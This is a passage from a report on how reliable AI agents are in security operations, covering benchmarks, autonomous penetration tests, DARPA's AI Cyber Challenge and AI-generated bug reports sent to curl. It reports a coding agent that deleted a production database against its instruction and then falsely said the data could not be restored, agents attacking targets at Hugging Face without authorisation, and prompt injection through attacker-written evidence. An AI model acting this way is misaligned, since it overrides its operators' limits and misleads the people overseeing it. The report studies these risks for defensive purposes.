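In recovery, haste can make things worse. A company that restores a server before it has found all the intruder's ways in may have to restore it again. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now delete backups, so an agent that overwrites a surviving copy by mistake could destroy the last good one. Permanent changes are risky for similar reasons. Alias Robotics acknowledges in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that its own agent made a configuration error "at machine speed" in a simulation while changing passwords across a corporate network.

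Fast containment doesn't necessarily need an agent. Velisaris notes that security tools on individual computers already respond automatically, because they have all the relevant facts about the machine. He also describes a fixed rule that quarantines any non-server computer that shows recognised malicious activity. An agent has to query several systems and reason about the answers, so a rule like this will usually be faster and has a better chance of containing an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds.

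Velisaris's rule can't run if nobody has recorded whether the computer is a server. He says the agent, ATOM, can still act by inferring from the computer's name and place in the network that it is a workstation. That would save time, but the inference is a guess, and the agent may isolate a production server by mistake if the server has a misleading name. Speed is a reason to automate the clear cases, but whether an agent should also act alone in unclear ones depends on how often it guesses correctly.

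### Approval given in advance

A security operations centre can keep human approval and still respond in seconds if people approve the response actions before an attack. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

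For example, a SOC could let its agent isolate staff laptops, but not servers, when a laptop runs known malware or contacts an address that attackers use. The SOC might cap this at ten laptops an hour and end each isolation after 30 minutes unless an analyst extends it. The agent would page the analyst every time, and it would need approval to isolate an eleventh laptop or any server. People would still decide what the agent may do, but they would decide before an attack, for a whole class of cases.

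Several proponents of autonomy accept limits like these. *Assume autonomy* lists tight constraints and quick reversal among its conditions for trusting an autonomous defence. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout also argues that human-speed operations will struggle, but he warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in critical environments the wrong defensive action "can be as disruptive as the attack itself". The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about how much humans should authorise in advance.

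The Australian guidance is partly unclear about advance approval, because it also recommends that a person approve "high impact or state-changing actions", and isolating a laptop changes its state. Read literally, that would require an analyst to approve each isolation at the time, which would defeat the purpose of approving it in advance. The two recommendations are consistent only if advance approval counts as a person's approval.

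Approving an agent's actions in advance also has weaknesses. The people who approve an action can't know the circumstances in which the agent will take it. Isolating a laptop for 30 minutes is normally harmless, but not if its owner is using it to run a hospital's emergency line. An attacker who learns what triggers the isolation can set it off, for instance by faking suspicious activity on the security team's laptops. Advance approval doesn't help against an intruder who stays hidden for 122 days without triggering a response.

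The hardest attacks to contain are those that no small, reversible action can stop. Once the Hugging Face intruder held credentials for several groups of servers, isolating one machine would not have been enough, so the company had to revoke credentials and rebuild servers. Kutscher describes a harder case. Many companies run dozens of virtual servers on one physical machine, under software called a hypervisor, and ransomware groups now attack the storage beneath it to disable all the virtual servers at once. Cutting off the hypervisor may interrupt every service on it, but the company may lose them all if the agent waits for approval. A narrow advance permission would not cover such a shutdown. The company can still shorten the wait by deciding beforehand who may order a shutdown and making sure that person answers at any hour.

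## How often do language models get security facts wrong?

Whether an agent should act alone on an unclear alert depends on how often it gets the facts right. It can get them wrong in at least five ways, any of which could happen with the Lisbon and Singapore logins.

The agent may hallucinate, meaning it produces plausible output that is false or unsupported, such as a report that the employee used the Singapore device last month when no log contains such a login. It may omit a detail, such as a new rule that forwards the employee's email to an outside address. It may draw a wrong inference from correct evidence, such as concluding that the employee must have logged in from Singapore because the password was right, although a thief with a stolen password would leave the same record. It may lack local knowledge. For example, the IT staff may know that the company's new VPN routes traffic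 through Singapore, but no log records this. Its confidence may also be misplaced, as when it claims to be 95% sure in cases where it is right 70% of the time.

An agent's omissions are harder to notice than its inventions. If the agent reports a login that never happened, an analyst can check the logs and find no record of it. But if the agent leaves out a forwarding rule, nothing in the report shows that it is missing. The analyst can find the rule only by searching the account's activity again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

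### Reading threat reports

Security companies publish reports on who is attacking, which software vulnerabilities the attackers exploit and how they get in. SOCs use this threat intelligence to decide what to patch and what to look for. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024, on 350 such reports. The reports averaged 3,009 words, whereas earlier tests with better results had used passages of about 20 to 100 words. For each report, the models had to identify the attacking group, when its campaign began, which vulnerabilities it exploited and how it got in.

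Precision is the share of the items a model lists that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that it lists. For vulnerabilities, precision was 67% to 72% and recall was 87% to 90%. If attackers had exploited ten vulnerabilities, a model would typically have listed about nine of them, plus about four that didn't belong. A SOC that patched from this list would waste some work on the wrong entries and leave about one exploited vulnerability unpatched.

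Mezzi and colleagues point out that a report on one attack often mentions other groups and older campaigns, so a model can wrongly add a real vulnerability that belongs to a different attack. An analyst who only checked that the vulnerability appears in the report would not catch this mistake.

The models did much worse from memory. Given only a group's name and description, they named its country correctly 70% to 78% of the time but listed at most 17% of the vulnerabilities it had exploited. A SOC should therefore give a model the source text instead of relying on what the model learned in training.

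Mezzi and colleagues tested consistency by running each prompt ten times with settings meant to make the output repeatable. Scores varied by at most two percentage points when the models read reports and six when they answered from memory. The researchers call the models inconsistent, but two points is a small range. A more serious concern is that the answers may change between runs even when the scores barely do, because two runs could each miss one in ten vulnerabilities but miss different ones.

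GPT-4o was the only model tested that provided the probabilities behind its answers, so calibration could be measured only for it. For vulnerabilities, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 28 percentage points on average, and by 35 when the prompt included worked examples. An automated system that accepted every answer above some confidence level would therefore let through more errors than its owner expected.

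Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the task, had mixed results, although Mezzi and colleagues also conclude that it helps little. It raised Gemini's precision on how attackers got in from 68% to 89%, but lowered its precision on campaigns from 77% to 61%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o and Mistral have identical scores on all four kinds of fact, which is unlikely for two different models and may be a reporting error.

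*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta and CrowdStrike, includes 588 multiple-choice questions about 45 threat reports. Models answered 43% to 53% correctly when they saw the pages as images, and five to ten percentage points more when they got the text. Another 609 questions were about malware. Models had to interpret records of everything a malicious program did on an isolated machine, and they got only 23% to 34% right.

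The models could have got these scores even if most of the options they chose were correct, because a question could have several correct options and a model scored only if it chose all of them and nothing else. Four correct choices out of five earned no points. Random guessing would have scored under 2% on either test. Malware scores published before October 2025 are unreliable because the test's code had a bug. Deason and colleagues corrected the scores after Microsoft staff found it.

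### Investigating an alert

In an investigation, the agent also has to choose where to look. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 589 questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company. For each question, the agent starts from an alert and must find one fact, such as the identifier of a particular account, by querying 57 tables of logs. A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer that contains the fact one step earlier in the trail scores 0.4, so an average of 0.6 means at most 60% of the answers were right.

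GPT-4o scored 0.293. In the 2026 version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.582, both above the 0.562 that Microsoft (2025) had reported for GPT-5. Mezzi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, so the error rates they found are probably too high for newer models.

The agents depended heavily on alerts from other tools. When Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.26 to 0.21, and when they left only those tables, it rose to 0.46. Part of the rise comes from the test's design, because they built the questions from the alerts. But it also suggests that a model is better at investigating an attack that another tool has detected than at finding one in raw logs.

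*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested the harder task. It gave agents 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no alert, and asked them to mark the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of them on average. A SOC might not need an agent to find every malicious event, since one correct flag can be enough to start an investigation. The benchmark's publisher, Simbian, sells AI agents for SOCs, so it benefits if models look inadequate without a product built around them.

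Agents also miss attacks when they start from an alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of logs that included a simulated intrusion. The logs produced 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. GPT-4.1 investigated each alert using five common agent designs, ranging from a single pass with a few searches to several investigations and a majority vote. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

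Empty searches were a large part of the problem. A design that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as a sign that nothing had happened, even though the query could have missed the relevant records, perhaps by covering the wrong hour. Harder alerts may also produce more empty searches, which would explain some of the gap. A new design by the same researchers, which requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert, missed only 3.1% of attack alerts.

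*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite bias. The researchers gave models extracts from system logs and asked whether each showed an attack. On logs from a US defence research programme, all five models recognised all five attacks, but they also flagged between 8% (GPT-5) and 80% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the harmless extracts. The models' explanations suggest that unusual names and heavy activity often caused the false alarms.

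The most likely reason for the difference is who gathered the evidence. A model that receives a long extract can nearly always find something odd in it, whereas an agent that must search may find nothing and close the case. This explanation is uncertain because the two tests also used different models and data. A SOC can't assume that its agent will lean towards either false alarms or missed attacks.

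In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) report much better results from four small models. The alert read only "Suspicious behaviour", and no model recognised the attack in any run when given just a summary of the logs. Once the models could choose searches from a menu and write some of their own, they recognised it in 81% to 100% of runs. On logs from a quiet period, they wrongly reported an attack in only 2 of 400 runs.

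However, every run used the same attack or the same quiet period, so the results show consistency more than accuracy across different cases. The attack was also easy to spot, with 286 failed logins to a single account. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but answered "uncertain" in all 100 quiet runs, so a SOC that sent uncertain cases to analysts would have saved no work on harmless alerts by using it.

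| Test | Published | Newest models | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezzi and colleagues | March 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% of vulnerabilities listed, without examples |
| Deason and colleagues | September 2025 | Models before GPT-5 and Claude 4 | 34% of malware questions fully correct |
| Wu and colleagues | July 2025, updated 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 | 0.606, with partial credit |
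| Chona and colleagues | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% of malicious events found |
| Anand and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All five attacks, with 8% of harmless extracts flagged |
| Tsegai and colleagues | October 2026 | GPT-4.1 | 60% of attack alerts caught by a common design |

The best current agents may make fewer mistakes than these scores suggest, because the tests used older models. Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026 but ran their five designs on a model from 2025. The newest leading models in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026. None of the tests includes GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardened network.

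### Why a score is not an error rate

Attacks usually account for a far larger share of alerts in a benchmark than in a SOC. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% of the alerts belonged to the attack. Their published scores imply that the best of the five designs escalated 134 attack alerts and one harmless one, so 99% of its escalations were right. Ndichu and colleagues cite a base rate of 0.01% for one SOC, which is 100 attack alerts in a million. With the same error rates, the design would escalate about 60 of those 100 along with about 980 harmless alerts, so only 6% of its escalations would be right. This estimate is based on a single false alarm, so the real share could be much higher or lower.

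Benchmark data are also cleaner than data from a working SOC. In the same test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for rejected web requests, and no harmless alert came from either rule. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, better than any agent in the study did. In a working SOC, broken software and harmless visitors would trigger the same rules, so the filter would be far less useful. The 225 alerts also came from one simulated campaign, so a SOC that missed 40% of them might still have caught the intruder from the rest.

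Multiple-choice questions give the model a list that contains the answer, which an agent investigating a real alert doesn't have, but all-or-nothing marking penalises answers that an analyst would find useful. Deason and colleagues warn against reading their scores as predictions of accuracy in production, and say organisations will probably want to build tests from their own data. *SecRespond* (2026) comes closer to real work by having agents investigate a compromised system and write an incident report. However, the reports are graded against a checklist by another language model, which can also make mistakes.

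The hardest part of a benchmark to reproduce in a SOC is knowing which events are malicious. Benchmark researchers know because they staged the attack or have a record of it. If a SOC's agent wrongly dismisses an alert and nobody looks at it again, the alert stays on record as harmless. Checking a random sample of dismissals helps little when attacks are rare. In the example above, the agent misses about 40 attack alerts in a million, so a sample of 1,000 dismissed alerts would have only about a 4% chance of including one. A SOC can learn more by staging harmless copies of attacks on its own network and counting how many its agent misses.

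Published evidence from working SOCs is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies, and only a small subset tested a system in real operation.

### How errors add up

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps, such as identifying the right user, device and hour, and each step is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). With 50 steps, that falls to 36%. For all ten to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

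If ten steps are each 98% reliable and their errors are independent, all ten are right about 82% of the time. But errors are often not independent, and the chain does better than 82% if they tend to fall on the same cases. For example, if 2% of alerts concern computers with missing logs, and every step fails on those alerts but never on others, all ten steps are right 98% of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same alert, each step fails on a different 2% and all ten are right only 80% of the time. The result must lie between these two figures as long as each step is 98% reliable within the chain.

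The bigger risk is that steps are less reliable in a chain than when tested separately. If reliability fell by one percentage point per step, from 98% at the first to 89% at the tenth, all ten would be right only 51% of the time. Something similar may have happened in the test by Tsegai and colleagues. Their step-by-step design escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty searches.

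Agents can also recover from some mistakes, in which case the simple multiplication is too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that rewrote its queries whenever they failed or returned nothing, and reached the right answer. But their questions always had an answer in the database, so an empty result meant the agent should try again. In alert triage, an empty result may be correct, and no error message distinguishes it from the result of a faulty query.

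Errors can also coincide across whole investigations. All five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts, given their individual miss rates. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as with the copies of one agent discussed earlier. The later section on how agents detect and correct their own errors covers better checks.

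### When the attacker writes the evidence

Attackers can also cause errors deliberately, because they write some of the text that a security agent reads, including emails, file names, web requests and the contents of malicious programs. A language model receives this text in the same form as its owner's instructions and can't always tell the two apart. Prompt injection is text that exploits this to change what a model does. It could lead an agent to dismiss a real attack or act against a legitimate user.

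An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions, by planting false evidence such as the decoy activity at Hugging Face. Attackers can get around a fixed rule too, but an agent reads more kinds of text and draws looser conclusions from it, which gives them more ways to mislead it.

The error rates in this section mostly leave out attacks on the model itself. Mezzi and colleagues deliberately excluded them, and Anand and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade a model. Eilertsen and colleagues write that prompt injection "needs to be addressed" in their own system, and Ndichu and colleagues list resistance to hostile input among the field's persistent gaps.

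Unlike an accidental error, an induced error occurs where the attacker chooses. An agent that correctly judges 99% of ordinary alerts could still be wrong every time about one kind of attack. If an attacker discovers that weakness, the agent's average accuracy offers no protection. Every SOC that uses the same agent may share the weakness. Repeating the investigation may not help, because the agent would read the same misleading text again.

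## How well do security agents perform when they work alone?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers knew the answers before the model started. In other trials, agents worked for hours or days on live networks and real software without anyone correcting them. Most of these agents looked for vulnerabilities rather than judging alerts, partly because a reviewer can often confirm a vulnerability by reproducing it. People still watched the agents or checked their results afterwards, so "alone" here means only that nobody helped with the task.

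### A penetration test on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers also ran ARTEMIS, an agent they had built, and scored its first ten hours of work.

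In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and sends out sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. When a session ends, the software summarises the work and starts a new session from the summary, so ARTEMIS can run far longer than most agents. OpenAI's coding agent Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Code refused the task. Codex and one version of ARTEMIS both used GPT-5, but Codex scored 38.6 points and that version of ARTEMIS scored 53.2. A SOC therefore can't predict an agent's performance from its model alone.

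The best version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid (82%). It combined several models and cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour quoted in the paper's summary is the price of the GPT-5 version, which came seventh with six valid findings out of 11 (55%).

Neither price includes supervision. A member of the research team watched every agent session and could end it at any time, while one of the university's IT staff monitored the network. The agents therefore had humans on the loop, although the supervisors saw nothing unsafe or out of scope. If the person watching cost $60 an hour, the cheaper version would cost $78 an hour, more than a professional. If one person watched five agents, the cost would fall to $30 an hour per agent.

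The ranking also depends on the scoring, which gave points for severity and technical difficulty and deducted none for invalid findings. Two professionals made 13 valid findings each, so ARTEMIS would have come third if ranked by the number of valid findings. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that the network's defences would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether ARTEMIS could have evaded a security operations centre (SOC).

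ARTEMIS has a triage module that reviews each finding before submission. It checks that the finding is plausible, in scope and new, tries to reproduce the vulnerability, then rates its severity and writes a report. If a finding fails, the module returns it to the supervising model with an explanation.

ARTEMIS still reported false positives. In one case, it tried default passwords on a website, received the reply "200 OK", and reported that it had logged in. But the logins had failed and the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen at once. Repeating the request would probably have produced the same reply, so reproducing a finding is a weak check if it repeats the original misreading. Of the professionals' 71 findings, 69 were valid. The second-placed version of ARTEMIS rated both of its invalid findings high or critical, so a security team working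 in order of severity would have investigated them early.

ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found they could control a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that lets people operate a computer from a web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the page and reported minor misconfigurations instead. But its reliance on text commands helped with an old Dell management server, whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers could not connect. The professionals gave up on that server, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in with curl, a command-line tool for transferring data.

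In a follow-up test, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It then found each one at least once, which suggests that it could exploit them but had trouble locating them without help. Newer models may be better at locating vulnerabilities, since all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

### A competition that barred human help

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition run by DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. Teams built systems that find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, says the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. In the August 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

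DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that, of the 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, the competing systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. In *SoK* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues, who include organisers and members of the winning team, later put the totals for unplanted vulnerabilities at 25 found and 12 with patches.

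These totals combine the results of seven systems, so an organisation that ran only one would find fewer. Even the winner, Team Atlanta, got no results on one Java project because its system failed without reporting an error.

Zhang and colleagues also tried fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. The competing systems found 22 that fuzzing had missed. In 15 of those cases, the task had directed the system to a recent change in the code. Language models also helped when an input had to follow a complicated format, such as a PDF containing a form.

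The scoring rewarded speed and penalised wrong submissions. A patch was worth up to six points and proof that a vulnerability existed was worth up to two, but both values fell by as much as half as the deadline approached. Systems could also group a vulnerability, its patch and any related alert into one report, gaining up to seven points if the links were right and losing up to seven if they were wrong.

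The organisers then reduced each system's total on a challenge according to its accuracy, the share of its submissions that were right. A system lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the accuracy. A system could therefore make a fair number of mistakes and lose little of its total, but the penalty grew quickly once most of its submissions were wrong.

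The penalty for inaccuracy kept Theori, a security company, out of second place. Only 31.7% of its patches were right, so it lost 16.3 points and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, winning $1.5 million instead of $3 million. But the penalty was only about 7% of Theori's score, which is mild for a system that got two-thirds of its patches wrong. The scoring hardly counted the time software maintainers would have spent reading those patches.

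Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams' scores to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but then stopped scoring, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. If a security operations center's agent stopped like this, staff might take the lack of alerts to mean there were no attacks, so the center needs a separate alarm for when the agent stops working.

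No one helped the systems write patches, but according to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers had to validate the submitted patches by hand after the competition. Automated tests would have missed many errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave the competition's vulnerabilities to Claude Code, human experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches (38%) that had passed every automated check. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. Others changed what the program did. One, for example, rewrote links inside an archive when it should only have checked them.

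The most accurate competitors did better, but experts rejected 16% to 21% of the patches from two of the leading teams. The Claude Code test used a model from February 2025, so current agents may make fewer such errors. But an agent that installs its own patches once they pass the tests could still break a working service without anyone noticing at first.

After the final, DARPA offered bonuses for fixing important open-source software, and the teams kept using their systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. In this phase, DARPA also tracked how they worked with the software's maintainers.

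### Who pays for checking the reports?

The maintainers of curl, the tool that ARTEMIS used on the old Dell server, know how much work this checking can take. Software on billions of devices relies on curl, but the project's security team has only seven members. In 2019, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, started a bounty program that paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. The program brought in reports of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards.

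Language models made it easy to write a convincing report about a vulnerability that didn't exist. By July 2025, Stenberg estimated that about 20% of submissions were worthless AI-generated reports, which he called "AI slop". The team had confirmed more than 15% of reports in earlier years, but confirmed less than 5% in 2025. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled some of the people whose reports looked more careful.

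Three or four members of the curl team worked on each report, usually for at least half an hour each. If three people spend half an hour each on a report and one report in 20 is real, the team spends 30 hours for every vulnerability it confirms, or about ten hours if 15% of reports are real. Some members had only about three hours a week to work on curl.

Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't work either, because they could open new accounts. In January 2026, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the rewards would stop at the end of that month.

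These reports are only indirect evidence about agents, because people submitted them and nobody knows how many had used an agent rather than a chatbot. Stenberg also blamed the reward, which gave people a reason to submit anything that might pay. But an autonomous agent would burden maintainers in the same way, because whoever runs it can produce another report with little effort, while the maintainers have to investigate each one in case it is real.

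AI has also helped curl. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, he then accepted an offer to have Anthropic's Mythos model search the code. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) says his team confirmed one, judged three to be false positives, and considered the last an ordinary bug.

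A larger test followed in November 2026, after curl joined OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. One automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

The fix suggested in the completely wrong report would have replaced safe code with code that had the vulnerability the report described. If curl had let the scanner install its own fixes, this one would have made the software less secure. Some of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to read a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg published his account. He said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

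### How many findings do reviewers confirm?

| Source of the claims | Claimed | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, university network | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS with several models, university network | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5, university network | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Mythos, curl, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| OSS-Scanner, curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 11% |

The two results from 2026 are the lowest, but they don't show that agents got worse, because the targets differed. The university network had servers with default passwords, whereas people have been searching curl for vulnerabilities for decades. When few real vulnerabilities remain, even a careful search will produce a high share of false claims, just as most alarms are false when attacks are rare. The confirmation rate on one target is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another.

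The rate also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. OSS-Scanner identified a real problem in 41 of its 45 reports (91%), but it usually overstated the problem's severity. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. His team had also recently raised its standard for vulnerabilities, so it might have confirmed more of the reports a year earlier.

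Reports with a low confirmation rate can still be worthwhile if the findings matter and checking them takes little effort. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, nearly as many as its bug bounty produced in almost seven years. It is unclear how many of these AI helped to find, but the reports now arriving seem to include many real vulnerabilities as well as invalid ones.

Confirmation rates also don't count the vulnerabilities an agent missed. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in curl, so an agent's misses there can't be counted. The AI Cyber Challenge's organisers could count misses because they planted the vulnerabilities, and the seven systems together missed nine of the 63.

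### Closing alerts and containing attacks

There is less evidence about agents that close alerts without approval. In a similar task in the AI Cyber Challenge, systems had to decide which of 13 alerts from code-scanning tools were real. Eight were real and five were false. Among systems that judged every alert, the two best results Zhang and colleagues report were ten and nine correct answers, compared with eight for calling every alert real.

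Other teams answered only when they had an input that triggered the flaw. Two of them made no mistakes on the alerts they answered, although one team answered only a single alert. Team Atlanta's system wrongly matched its evidence to two false alerts. Requiring such an input helps confirm a real alert, but it can't justify closing a false one, because failing to trigger a flaw doesn't show it's absent. A SOC agent has the same difficulty when it searches the logs for an intruder and finds nothing. Thirteen alerts are too few to estimate an error rate, and alerts about code differ from alerts about logins.

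The published evidence on containment comes mostly from vendors and simulations, such as Alias Robotics's own figures and the CyberAlly war games described earlier. Neither shows how often an agent would isolate the wrong machine in a working company.

### An agent that deleted a live database

A case from software development shows what can happen when an agent has access to a live system. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission, but it deleted the production database, which held the application's live records. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore function and it worked.

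Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin's instruction was only text, which the model could fail to follow, but an agent without access to the live database could not have deleted it. The agent's false claim about recovery might have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. A SOC should therefore limit an agent's permissions in the systems it uses and not rely on the agent to judge whether its mistakes are reversible.

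The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 failed by attacking targets they did not have permission to attack, rather than by getting a fact wrong.

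## Do analysts and language models work better together?

An agent that can only read data can't delete a database or lock the wrong account. Many security teams therefore use language models as assistants and leave every decision to an analyst. Analysts often like this arrangement, but it is harder to establish whether the two make better decisions together than either would alone.

### What analysts ask for

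eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks around the clock, gave its analysts access to GPT-4 in 2023. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed the 3,090 queries that 45 of them sent over ten months. About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, and a typical one asked what a command does. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

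Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to receive evidence and make the decision themselves. That may explain why analysts asked the model for few verdicts, but they may also have known that it lacked the necessary evidence. It had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential data. For the Lisbon and Singapore logins, it could have explained what a VPN is but could not have checked whether the employee uses one.

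The 4% figure also understates the model's possible influence. When analysts asked what a command does, the answer often included warnings about suspicious behaviour and suggested next steps. For example, an explanation that a command "is trying to login" without a password is close to a verdict, even if the analyst didn't ask for one.

Use of the model grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only lightly. A few stopped after a bad experience, such as two wrong answers in a row or a refusal. The growth suggests that some analysts found the model useful, but Singh and colleagues did not measure whether it made them faster or more accurate. CSIRO, the Australian research agency, plans to follow up with two years of data, according to its *AI cybersecurity study*.

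### Where practitioners draw the line

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. One practitioner objected that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms". One SOC was unsure whether its customers would accept model-written text in reports, but an engineer there later told the researchers that it had put the system into production.

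Two analysts disagreed about automatic responses to an attack. One considered them too risky. The other thought delay was riskier than a mistake, because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. They mainly disagreed about F, the cost of disrupting legitimate activity discussed earlier, which varies from account to account. The analyst who opposed automation works for a SOC that protects other companies, while the one who favoured it works in-house. This may have affected their views, since an outside provider has to explain each mistaken lock to a customer.

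Some companies already automate part of this work. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said it had deployed a language model to help triage "impossible traveler" alerts, the same kind as in the case of the Lisbon and Singapore logins.

A SOC manager described a model that repeatedly flagged the company's nightly backups as suspicious. A large encrypted transfer at night can look like data theft, and the model didn't have the backup schedule. An analyst who knew the schedule could dismiss the alert in seconds, but would have to do it again the next night unless someone gave the model the schedule.

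About half of the practitioners blamed such errors on missing context rather than on the model. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, but only one reported using it. If the backup schedule were among those documents, the model might stop flagging the transfers. Until then, the analyst and the model have different information, which is a good reason to expect them to do better together than alone.

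A majority also wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This makes sense when a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. But a model that flags every backup already errs in that direction, and if it flags too much, analysts end up with the workload it was supposed to reduce.

It is also unclear who should check the models' output. Some practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which conflicts with the common view that models help junior staff most. Most of the practitioners rated over-reliance (accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs) as the greatest risk. These are opinions from volunteers who already had experience with language models, and some admitted they didn't understand how the models work. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 892 posts on three Reddit forums about cybersecurity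 and also found substantial use of language models, along with concerns about reliability and data leaks.

### An agent in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts used an agent on real alerts. Two doctoral students spent 14 months as Tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university and built an agent, the Companion, around the work they did. When an analyst gives it a ticket (the record of an alert), the Companion searches the logs, identifies the device and its owner, and checks outside addresses against threat databases. It then drafts the report the analyst would otherwise write. Its tools can only read data, so a failed investigation wastes time but changes nothing in the SOC's systems.

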